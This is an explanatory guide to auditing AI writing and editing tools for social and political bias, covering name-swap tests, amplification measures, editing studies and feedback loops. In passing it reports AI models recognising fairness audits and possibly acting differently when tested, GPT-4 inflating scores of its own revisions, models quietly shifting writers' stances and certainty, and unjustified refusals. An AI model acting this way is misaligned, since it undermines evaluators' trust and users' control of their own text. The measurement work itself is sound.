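3. Make one copy of the notes for each name, changing only the name and pronouns, and use software to confirm that nothing else differs.
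4. Generate several letters from each copy, in new sessions with the tool's memory switched off.
5. Replace the names and pronouns in the finished letters with neutral ones, shuffle the letters and score them.
6. Subtract the scores within each set of notes, then average the differences.

For the second step, Hossain and colleagues wrote four biographies that balanced active and cooperative content, and they checked the balance with a classifier and an independent expert. For the third, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes an automatic check on 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions, that rejected any difference outside the inserted cues.

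Some words change with gender even in a perfect swap. Wan and colleagues list the nouns that most distinguished ChatGPT's letters about men from those about women, including "actor" and "father" for men and "actress" and "mother" for women. These words may have come from the swapped biographies, so the tester should leave them out of the score.

The number of names matters as much as the number of letters. Every set of notes can appear under both a woman's name and a man's, but each name belongs to only one group, so a thousand letters about Anna and Adam can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of those two names. Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the individual answers, as the independent units. The tester can do the same by resampling both names and sets of notes when calculating a confidence interval.

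The audit also needs a null test, which reruns identical inputs to measure how much the output varies when nothing has changed. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), which audited written feedback on students' essays, resubmitted 300 essays unchanged for this purpose. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment in which a medical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of identical reruns. If 9% of that agent's decisions changed after a name swap, the name would probably account for few of those changes.

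### Scoring free text

For letters about men and women, the formula for the agency gap is:

agency gap = average share of active sentences in letters about men − average share in letters about women

"She led our move to a new billing system" counts as active. "She was a warm presence on the team" counts as communal, the researchers' term for language about warmth and cooperation. Suppose the tool writes one letter about a woman and one about a man from each of four sets of notes:

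| Notes | Active sentences: woman | Active sentences: man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing system | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 0.20 |
| Sales | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 0.10 |
| Help desk | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 2 of 5 (0.40) | −0.10 |
| Recruitment | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The agency gap is 0.15, but with only four pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. If the differences stayed this variable, the tester would need about 136 sets of notes to reliably detect a gap of 0.05.

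The second row shows a weakness of the measure. Both sales letters have three active sentences, but the woman's has an extra sentence about her kindness, which lowers her share of active sentences. The tester should report the number of active sentences as well as the share.

Classifiers usually do the labeling. The one that Hossain and colleagues used labeled about 92% of test sentences correctly. If a classifier like this mislabels both classes of sentence equally often, a true gap of 0.10 will appear as about 0.083. A classifier that treats "she" as a sign of warmth could distort the results more, by creating a gap between letters that differ only in their pronouns. To check for this, the tester can swap only the pronouns in some finished letters and score them again.

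Hossain and colleagues introduced a second measure, the stereotype congruence rate, for text that recommends a career. An occupation counts as stereotypically female if women hold more than 60% of its jobs in US labor statistics, and as stereotypically male if men do. The rate is the share of texts that recommend an occupation stereotypical for the person's gender. Texts that recommend a balanced occupation are included in the total but never count as matches.

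The model's stereotype-match rate was 0.351 with neutral instructions and 0.740 with deliberately biased ones. With neutral instructions, the model treated men and women alike, recommending stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of each group, and nearly all the matches came from the men. The match rate can be misleading because a model that told everyone to become an engineer would score 0.5 without treating anyone differently. Comparing the share of stereotypically male occupations recommended to each group is a better test.

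Sentiment measures how positive a text is, so it is less useful for recommendation letters, nearly all of which are positive. For *What's in a Name?* (2024), a study of 1,400 letters written by GPT-3.5, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues planned to compare emotional tone but dropped the measure because almost every letter had the same near-maximum score. Comparing sentiment can also miss a stereotype. In one paired test in *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku described one group as assertive and goal-oriented and the other as compassionate and adaptable. The study recorded "no bias" because both descriptions were positive.

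Length is simple to compare, and a shorter letter may mean that the tool had less to say about someone.

An audit should count each group's invented claims by topic as well as in total, because two groups can have the same rate even if the tool invents awards for men and friendly personalities for women. Wan and colleagues concluded that invented sentences amplify gender bias, but their results don't establish this. The invented sentences about women were less active than the full letters. For men, the researchers tested only whether the invented sentences were more active, and the p-value of 1.00 means that these were also less active than the full letters. Invention may therefore have made the letters about both groups less active. To show amplification, the gender gap in active language would have to be larger among invented sentences than among supported ones.

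### Audits of recommendation letters since 2023

Wan and colleagues' 2023 comparison of swapped Wikipedia biographies covered 6,028 letters by ChatGPT and 4,228 by Alpaca. Letters about men had a larger share of active sentences, with t-values of 10.5 for ChatGPT and 8.4 for Alpaca. These values are large partly because the samples were large. If half of ChatGPT's letters were about men, its t-value corresponds to a real but modest difference of about 0.27 standard deviations.

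Kaplan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for recommendation letters, giving it only a name and a purpose, such as a research position or a "kind colleague award". Letters for women used more communal or doubt-raising language for four of the six prompts. Differences in achievement language favored men for some prompts and women for others, so a tester who used only one prompt could have reported a bias in either direction.

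*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) extended this work to race, using 5,400 prompts for biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral consistently described Black women in less active language. Instructions meant to reduce the bias often increased it, so a company should repeat the audit after adding one.

Audits of newer models' prose have found much smaller differences between names. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty pairs of prompts in October 2025 about applicants named either Hannah or Eric for training in orthopedic surgery. The letters for Hannah averaged 310 words and those for Eric 305. Active words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and the shares of communal words were just as close.

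The paper nevertheless concludes that the letters contain "systematic gender-based linguistic differences". This conclusion rests on three of 30 language measures with p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce 1.5 on average. If the measures were independent, three or more would occur by chance about 19% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test with the name Alex, changing only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared and a different one appeared.

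The study doesn't rule out bias either. It had only enough pairs to reliably detect differences of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, around twice the difference in ChatGPT's 2023 letters. Detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations would take about 110 pairs.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no systematic gender differences in length or in the use of active or communal words in German résumés written by several families of models. But word lists can miss how a sentence describes a person. For example, "She supported the leader" contains the word "leader" but doesn't describe her as one.

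A manager's writing style may affect a letter more than the employee's name does. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that workplace-writing prompts in a style associated with women led to shorter, simpler and less formal text, and that style had a stronger effect than names. The letter tool could therefore produce different letters for two managers who describe the same employee in different styles. Style is harder to audit than names, because rewriting notes in a different style can also change their meaning.

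### How the choice of cue affects the result

Auditors often treat a name, a dialect and an explicit statement of race as interchangeable ways to signal the same group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for advice about health, salaries and the law, in cases where race and gender should not affect the answer. The cues were first names, dialect (for race only), earlier conversations with the user, and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male".

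For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. They then calculated how closely these movements matched, using correlations in which 1 is a perfect match:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same racial group | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit statements, same group | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same group | about 0.7 |
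| Dialect and other cues, same group | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue thus affected the answers more than the group it signaled. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed an advantage for White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender cues also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine combinations. An audit with only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a conclusion that depends on the cue is a weak basis for calling a model biased or fair.

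One reason for the disagreement is that models don't always infer a person's group from a cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified users with names associated with Black Americans as Black only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. An audit that finds no effect of names may mean that the model didn't infer the group from them. Asking the model to infer the group from the same notes is a useful check, although its answer may not reflect what it does when writing a letter.

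Cues for race or gender also carry other information. The dialect prompts had simpler sentences, and one small model answered them differently even though it never inferred that the user was Black. Names also convey age and social class. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested preferred names that were more popular and associated with older people, as well as female and stereotypically White names. If a tester compares outputs for Dorothy and Jayden, a difference could come from the age each name suggests as easily as from gender.

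Adding more gender signals to matched inputs can make bias harder to isolate. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the men's résumés open with adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's with ones such as "empathetic". An employer might reasonably value these traits differently for a particular job, so a difference in ratings would not be clear evidence of bias based on gender alone.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each cue's result along with the range. For the letter tool, the cues could be names with pronouns, pronouns alone, and titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." They limited answers to a number or to yes or no, so their study doesn't show how much the choice of cue affects letters.

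### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit with several groups, tasks and measures quickly becomes a large number of statistical tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planned 36 comparisons for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*: four groups, three kinds of decision (hiring, lending and medical triage) and three question formats. If there is no bias and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the expected number of false positives is:

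36 × 0.05 = 1.8

If an auditor runs 36 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a tool with no bias, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. An auditor who reports only the significant results will therefore usually report bias in an unbiased tool.

Two common corrections address this. Facchini used Holm's method, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It compares the kth smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/36 and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Suppose the three smallest of 36 p-values are these, and all the others are above 0.05:

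| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| 0.0040 | 0.0015 | 0.0042 |

Only the first result is significant under Holm's method, while all three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits an audit in which a single false accusation would do serious harm, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems to investigate further. Neither method can correct for tests that the auditor ran but left out of the calculation.

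*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search for bias differs from an audit. The researchers looked for everyday decisions that a model made differently for different groups. They covered 804 combinations of activity and group type, regenerated failed scenarios up to three times, and kept those with p-values below 0.05. With four independent attempts at each combination, about 150 cases could pass by chance. They kept 506, so many are probably real, but as the researchers acknowledge, the number can't be used as a rate of bias.

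Some participants in the study overlooked stereotypes that they found believable. When simulated women were more likely than simulated men to sound an alarm at a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal and another thought it was realistic. People who score recommendation letters should therefore answer specific questions, such as whether a sentence credits the employee with leading a project, instead of judging whether the letter seems biased.

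### A result of no bias, and effects of the audit itself

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of a question could reverse a bias. They fixed the main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

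None of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and none of the 12 tests found a difference between rating and ranking. An applicant's place in the list had an effect rivaling those of race and gender, though Young and Matthews mistakenly describe the paper as showing this for rating versus ranking. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The audit was not precise enough to establish that the effect of being listed first was really larger.

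To check what the audit could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.50, which it estimated at 0.48, and 0.25, but not 0.10 or 0.05. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty as large as the ranking penalty in the earlier study for hiring, but not for lending or triage. When applicants were rated one at a time, Black applicants had an advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant after correction.

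The researchers also found a serious mistake in one of their side experiments. After they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall by 0.32 points relative to White applicants', but the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. The letter tool's audit could have the same problem if the tester analyzed a subset of letters in which women's names happened to be paired with less detailed notes.

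Models may also recognize an audit and behave more carefully. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect the identical content. The models never volunteered that the request was such a test when they saw applications one at a time. A tester should therefore submit each set of notes separately, as a manager would.

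Young and Matthews' medical audit also found no reliable differences. It made 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, about 69 would be expected to pass a 5% test by chance. But in one part of the study, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. The models differed much more from one another, with the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranging from 6% to 93%. The researchers therefore recommend auditing every configuration that people will use.

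### A change of direction in résumé screening

The direction of bias can differ between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White Americans. They separately compared men and women using 13 of the models.

| Model | White advantage, percentage points | Male advantage, percentage points |
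|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | −0.61 | not given here |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | 0.11 |

The differences for GPT-5.4 mini are small enough to be due to chance. Every other model released since 2024 had either no clear racial gap or one favoring Black applicants, the largest being 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender comparison favored women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points.

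Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that developers' efforts to align their models reversed the bias. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and only one of the models dates from 2023. The experiment also used a single prompt and required a one-word answer, so the results may not carry over to letters. A model could call back more women and still describe them as less active. Audits should test for differences in both directions, because one-sided tests like those in Wan and colleagues' analysis of invented sentences can miss a reversal.

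### How developers measure political slant

Developers use a similar design to test whether their models favor one side in politics. Anthropic's test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing viewpoints, such as to write an essay for a policy and another against it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes scores for how well the model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*, a post on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse.

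OpenAI's test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies how politically charged a question is. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each framed from five ideological perspectives. An AI judge checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating charged language, expressing the model's own opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that its models were nearly objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

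Both tests depend on the AI judge. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers, then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. Companies are also grading their own products, and Particle.news reports that researchers want independent replication.

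A more basic objection is that equal treatment is only one idea of fairness. If the evidence strongly favors one side of a factual question, an accurate answer may look uneven. A model could also help both sides equally when asked but favor one in a summary meant to be neutral, and Anthropic's pairs might not reveal this. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. Plushcap, a site that summarizes company blogs, notes that the test also covers only US politics and single exchanges.

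Many researchers have tested models for political bias with the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Only a Little to the Left* that the quiz is not scientifically valid. It includes loaded statements and irrelevant ones, such as one about astrology. They compared it with questions from an established international survey, asking 11 older models each question in 30 ways. The quiz exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, and the measured bias often changed with the wording. Models trained to follow instructions still generally leaned left.

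Another approach is to ask readers whether they perceive a slant. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. These perceptions matter for trust, but they depend on the readers' own politics, so the sample should include people with a range of views.

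To audit a tool that drafts opinion pieces, a tester could request articles for and against the same proposals, then compare the length, supported arguments, unsolicited disclaimers and number of refusals on each side. Neutral requests on the same topics would show whether the tool favors one side by default.

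## Measuring whether a tool adds bias to the text it is given

A biased letter does not by itself show that the tool amplified anything. If managers' own drafts describe women as less active than men, a tool that follows those drafts closely will produce biased letters without adding to the bias. To find out what the tool adds, the tester scores its output and a reference in the same way and subtracts:

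amplification = bias in the output − bias in the reference

A negative result means the output is less biased than the reference. Zero means the tool passed the bias on unchanged. That bias can still harm the people in the letters, so the tester should also report the bias in the output.

### Where the measure comes from

The idea comes from image recognition. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a model that named the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. In the training photographs, 67% of the cooks were women, but the trained model labeled 84% of the cooks in new photographs as women, an amplification of 17 percentage points. Across all activities, the model strengthened the existing gender imbalance by an average of 5 points.

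This calculation can go wrong when one group is more common overall. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example from a second image collection, in which about 71% of the people were men. Men appeared in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the 2017 method treated ovens as associated with men. But 56% is less than 71%, so ovens were associated with women. The model exaggerated that association by predicting even fewer men with ovens, and the method recorded this as a reduction in bias.

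The 2017 method also mixes two kinds of error. A model might see a man and wrongly report a keyboard, or see a keyboard and wrongly report a man. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately. *DPA* (2024) restates their formula, which can be written as:

amplification = average of [y × Δ − (1 − y) × Δ] over all groups and properties

For a letter-writing tool, a property could be whether a letter credits the employee with leading a project. Δ is the change in that property's rate for one group, from the reference to the output. The value of y is 1 if the group and the property occur together in the reference more often than expected by chance, and 0 otherwise.

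Suppose 60% of managers' drafts about men and 50% of those about women credit the employee with leading a project. After the tool edits them, the rates are 70% and 45%. For men, y is 1 and Δ is 10 points. For women, y is 0 and Δ is −5 points, which the formula counts as 5 points of amplification. The average is 7.5 points, half of the 15-point increase in the gap between men and women (from 10 points to 25).

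The formula does not suit matched notes. When both groups have the same rate in the reference, y is 0 for both, so a 10-point rise for men and a 10-point fall for women cancel out, and the result is zero even though the tool has created a 20-point gap. Subtracting the gap in the reference from the gap in the tool's output avoids this problem.

### Choosing the reference

The same output can amplify bias relative to one reference and reduce it relative to another. Suppose a company has a tool write 1,000 short profiles of fictional engineers from prompts that don't specify gender, and 90% of the profiles use "he". This output amplifies bias if the reference is labor statistics showing that 84% of real engineers are men, but reduces it if the reference is 200 profiles, each written by a different person from the same prompts, of which 95% use "he".

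| Reference | Share of men | Amplification by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women | 50% | +40 points |
| Labor statistics | 84% | +6 points |
| Human writers | 95% | −5 points |

The tool exaggerates the imbalance in the workforce, but replacing the tool with human writers would make the profiles more male. A company worried about misrepresenting the profession would use the second row, and one deciding whether to adopt the tool would use the third. Neither row shows that 90% is acceptable. As Wang and Russakovsky warn, measuring amplification means treating the reference pattern as correct, so a tool that perfectly reproduced the imbalance of an unfair workforce would score zero.

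The reference has sampling error too. With only 200 human writers, the 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from −8.5 to −1.5 points, and most of that width comes from the human sample.

Training data is the original reference for measuring added bias, but outsiders can rarely see it. Recent human writing can also be a misleading reference, because some of it was probably drafted with AI. For an editing tool, using the user's own draft as the reference avoids both problems.

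### The editing test

An editing test compares three versions of each text:

1. Collect drafts that people wrote without AI.
2. Have a person revise each draft, with the same instructions and information that the tool will get.
3. Have the tool revise the original drafts several times.
4. Remove the labels, shuffle all the versions and score them in the same way.
5. Subtract the draft's score from the score of each revision.

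The human revision is needed for comparison because editing normally changes a text. Suppose the agency gap, the difference in active language between letters about men and letters about women, is 0.08 in managers' drafts, 0.07 after human editing and 0.12 after the tool's editing. The tool has increased the gap by 0.04 and left it 0.05 larger than human editing did.

Abdulhai and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion from the first paragraph, and expansion.

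The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings short distances in many directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no student essays. In general revisions, the models also used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, while the students' use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

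The results for lighter edits are less clear. When the models corrected grammar without seeing the expert's comments, the essays shifted only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. Adding the comments raised the shift from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments addressed claims and evidence as well as wording, which conflicted with the instruction to correct only grammar. Much of the shift under "grammar-only" instructions may therefore come from the comments. The experiment also did not include human editors who corrected only grammar, which would be the right comparison.

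The "minimal" instruction told the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for more than minimal edits. With the expert's comments, Claude's essays moved slightly further on a second scale under this instruction (0.225) than when Claude was asked to expand them (0.199). These results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a user asks for a few small corrections.

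Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models often changed the writer's position, usually in favor of self-driving cars. Their main text gives examples of this but no count, and not every example is a clear change of position. In one, Claude Haiku reversed a student's weighing of the pros and cons but still concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars. A tester can get a count by having readers label the position of every draft and revision without knowing who edited it. Even then, 86 essays may be too few to show bias. If a tool turned six essays in favor of self-driving cars and one against them, an unbiased tool would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time.

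The essays are also all on one topic, so they can't show whether the models favor technology, optimism or something else. The change in tone is uncertain too. In the general revisions, Abdulhai and colleagues found 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older open models improve essays from the same collection and other argumentative texts, and the English texts became more negative overall. They used different models and prompts, and a sentiment classifier instead of word counts, any of which could explain the contrast.

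### The same test on personal stories

Newer models make similar changes to a different kind of writing. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revise 300 personal stories under three instructions, which produced 2,700 rewrites. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 style markers in the same direction as one another. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

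Asking the models to "rewrite" the stories instead of "improve" them made almost no difference. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations, which is still large. GPT-5.4's average effect was less than half of Gemini's when both were asked to improve a story.

Both studies found fewer pronouns and a more formal style, but they interpret their embeddings differently. Abdulhai and colleagues treat movement between embeddings as a change in meaning. van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between the stories and their rewrites, where 1 is a perfect match, and concluded that the models had mainly changed the style. Embeddings alone can't show which interpretation is right. A more formal vocabulary can move a text's embedding without changing its meaning, while reversing a claim such as "the benefits outweigh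 the drawbacks" changes few words and may barely move it. To tell whether the meaning changed, someone has to compare the claims in the two versions.

The study of stories has no human revisions, so it shows how far the models moved from the drafts but not whether a human editor would have done the same. The pattern may also depend on what users ask for. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no consistent footprint in AI editing, and its editing prompts included requests to make a text friendlier, more formal or shorter, which would push texts in different directions.

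### When a change in style or stance counts as bias

A tool adds social bias when its changes affect groups differently, for example if it removes more of the active language from drafts about women than from drafts about men. A tool that makes every letter equally formal changes the style without favoring anyone. Testers can check for bias by comparing the size of the change between groups.

Changes in stance need a similar comparison. Suppose readers score essays from −1 (strongly against a proposal) to 1 (strongly for it), and two tools edit equal numbers of essays on each side:

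| | Essays against | Essays for | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | −0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Tool A | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tool B | −0.4 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

Tool A weakens the opinions in every essay equally, while Tool B shifts every essay toward supporting the proposal. An unbalanced set of drafts can make the two tools look alike. If three-quarters of the drafts opposed the proposal, Tool A's average shift would be +0.1 even though it favors neither side, so the tester should report the average shift separately for drafts on each side. A tool like A can still do harm, since a writer with a strong view probably wants the essay to keep it.

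Certainty can shift in the same way, as when "Anna may be our best analyst" becomes "Anna is our best analyst". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this change as the certainty of the output minus that of the source. When five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Across the scientific and medical tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

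People also exaggerate. By the same measure, 23.9% of the news versions written by journalists changed the certainty of the scientific findings, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different goals and information. GPT-5.4 mini judged the versions, and its verdicts matched the consensus of human readers more closely than the average individual reader's did.

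A tool can make many errors and still average zero if the errors cancel out. When Belem and colleagues added instructions, including one to preserve certainty, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it. As with the flip rate, the tester should report both the average and the share of texts that changed.

### Rewriting a text repeatedly

A manager may ask for five revisions of one letter, each based on the last. A small bias could grow with every round, or the letter could settle into the model's usual style. Two simple equations show the difference, with b as the agency gap after a given number of rewrites:

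growth: next b = 1.2 × b

convergence: next b = b + 0.2 × (0.20 − b)

In the first equation, each rewrite increases the gap by a fifth. In the second, each rewrite moves the gap a fifth of the way toward 0.20, the model's usual level.

| Rewrites | Growth from 0.10 | Convergence from 0.10 | Convergence from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
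| 5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

When the gap starts at 0.10, a tool that amplifies it and a tool that pulls text toward its usual style look the same for the first two rewrites. Amplification would also have to stop eventually, because a gap between two shares can't exceed 1. Including drafts with a large gap is a quicker way to tell the two apart, because those gaps will shrink if the tool is pulling text toward its usual style.

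*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a method by Perez and colleagues that uses this idea. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. A slope near 0 means that texts end with similar values regardless of their initial values, and a slope above 1 means that differences between texts grow. The value that texts converge to is the intercept divided by 1 minus the slope. In the example, the slope after five rewrites is 0.33 and the intercept is 0.13, which gives 0.20.

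These equations assume that each version depends only on the one before it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption in its study of repeated paraphrasing and translation. The assumption would not hold for a tool that uses the whole conversation to write each version.

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 improve 50 research abstracts ten times in a row, and the wording settled quickly. At a temperature of zero, the first round changed the text by 5.9% on average, measured in character edits, and the last by 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, small changes continued.

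A tool may add bias in the first round and leave the wording stable afterwards, so stable wording does not rule out added bias. Some properties also take longer to settle. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific sentences five times, most of the change in certainty came in the first round, but with sentences from radiology reports the change kept growing in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Five rounds are too few to show where that increase would stop.

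An older experiment shows why the tool should not judge its own revisions. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that revised their own translations and other answers, keeping a new version only if the model scored it higher. A person then rated some of the translations from Yoruba. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale at the start and by 14.6 points after ten rounds, although they had not measurably improved. The researchers call this tendency of a model to favor its own work self-bias, which is different from bias about social groups.

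### Training new models on model output

Bias can also build up over generations of models, if developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a case in which each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model, then trains a new model on all the data so far. If every model's output is at most δ more biased than its training data, the total amplification can never exceed:

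(m + k) / m × δ

The bias levels off because new human examples keep pulling the data back toward the original human level. Suppose 20% of the new examples come from people and each model adds 2 points of bias to whatever it learns. The data settles at 8 points above the human level, because a mixture of 20% human text at 0 and 80% model text at 10 averages 8. The model's output settles at 10 points, which matches the formula (5 × 2). If half the examples came from people, the output would settle at 4 points. With no human examples, the formula gives no limit.

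The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses its output. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely label will call them all nurses, while one that samples labels according to their probabilities will keep the original proportions.

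Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly fit this account. In photographs of activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labeled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds in which 80% of the new data came from models, the figure was 97%. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own completions. When it sampled its words at random, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. They suspect that this way of generating text broke the formula's assumption about δ.

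More recent experiments suggest that traits usually do not grow in this way. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave open models traits such as flattery or hostility to people, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. In most runs, the trait stayed about the same or faded. When the models trained on documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decline. Growth also tended to make the text less coherent.

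The exception was preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. Traits reliably grew when each round started from the previous round's model, but mostly did not when each round started from the original. The setup was deliberately simplified, and the researchers did not test gender or racial bias, so the results don't rule out a gradual rise in either.

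A writing tool can create a similar loop without training. If the letter tool saves its letters in the company's files, its retrieval step may later use them as examples for new ones. The company can prevent this by labeling the letters the tool drafted and excluding them from retrieval. It should also keep a collection of letters that managers wrote unaided as a reference, because new ones will be hard to find once most letters pass through the tool.

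## Experiments with people who write with the tool

An audit scores the tool's draft, but the manager decides what goes into the letter. If the tool describes Anna as "a warm and supportive presence", her manager might delete the phrase, reword it, or keep it and add a sentence about her kindness. The letter that reaches an employer may therefore be more or less biased than the draft, and measuring the difference requires an experiment with people who write with the tool.

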